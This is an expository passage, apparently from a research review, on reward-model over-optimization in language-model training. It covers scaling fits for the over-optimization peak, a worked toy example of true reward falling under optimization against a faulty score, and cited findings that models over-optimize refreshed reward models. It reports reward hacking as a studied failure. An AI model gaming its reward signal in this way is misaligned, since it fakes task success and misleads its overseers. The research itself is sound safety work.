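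The measured peaks followed this pattern. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 80.3 per cent for √M. The trend persisted when random errors reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels. Solving the problem with more comparisons therefore looks unpromising, because doubling √log M from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. But the law describes the height of the peak, not how far the reward falls afterwards. A 70-billion-parameter model may also be easier for a smaller model to imitate than people are.

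A small example that can be solved exactly shows why the location of the errors matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) starts from a policy with a true reward of 0.3085. One faulty score overrates two rare, bad outputs. As optimization against this score strengthens, the true reward rises to about 0.666 and then falls to 0.398. With selection of the best of several samples, the true reward peaks slightly higher, at 0.680, but then approaches 0.100. A second faulty score has the same largest error, 0.9, but on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. Limiting KL divergence is therefore not enough on its own, because no amount of optimization against the second score is safe.

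Collecting new feedback during training helps, but the benefit may be brief. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a reward model that predicted an expert model's numerical scores. Each update made its predictions match the expert's scores more closely again, but the language model over-optimized the new reward within 200 steps of reinforcement learning every time. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows over-optimization with diminishing gains. It also reports that models trained with DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way as they move further from the reference model.
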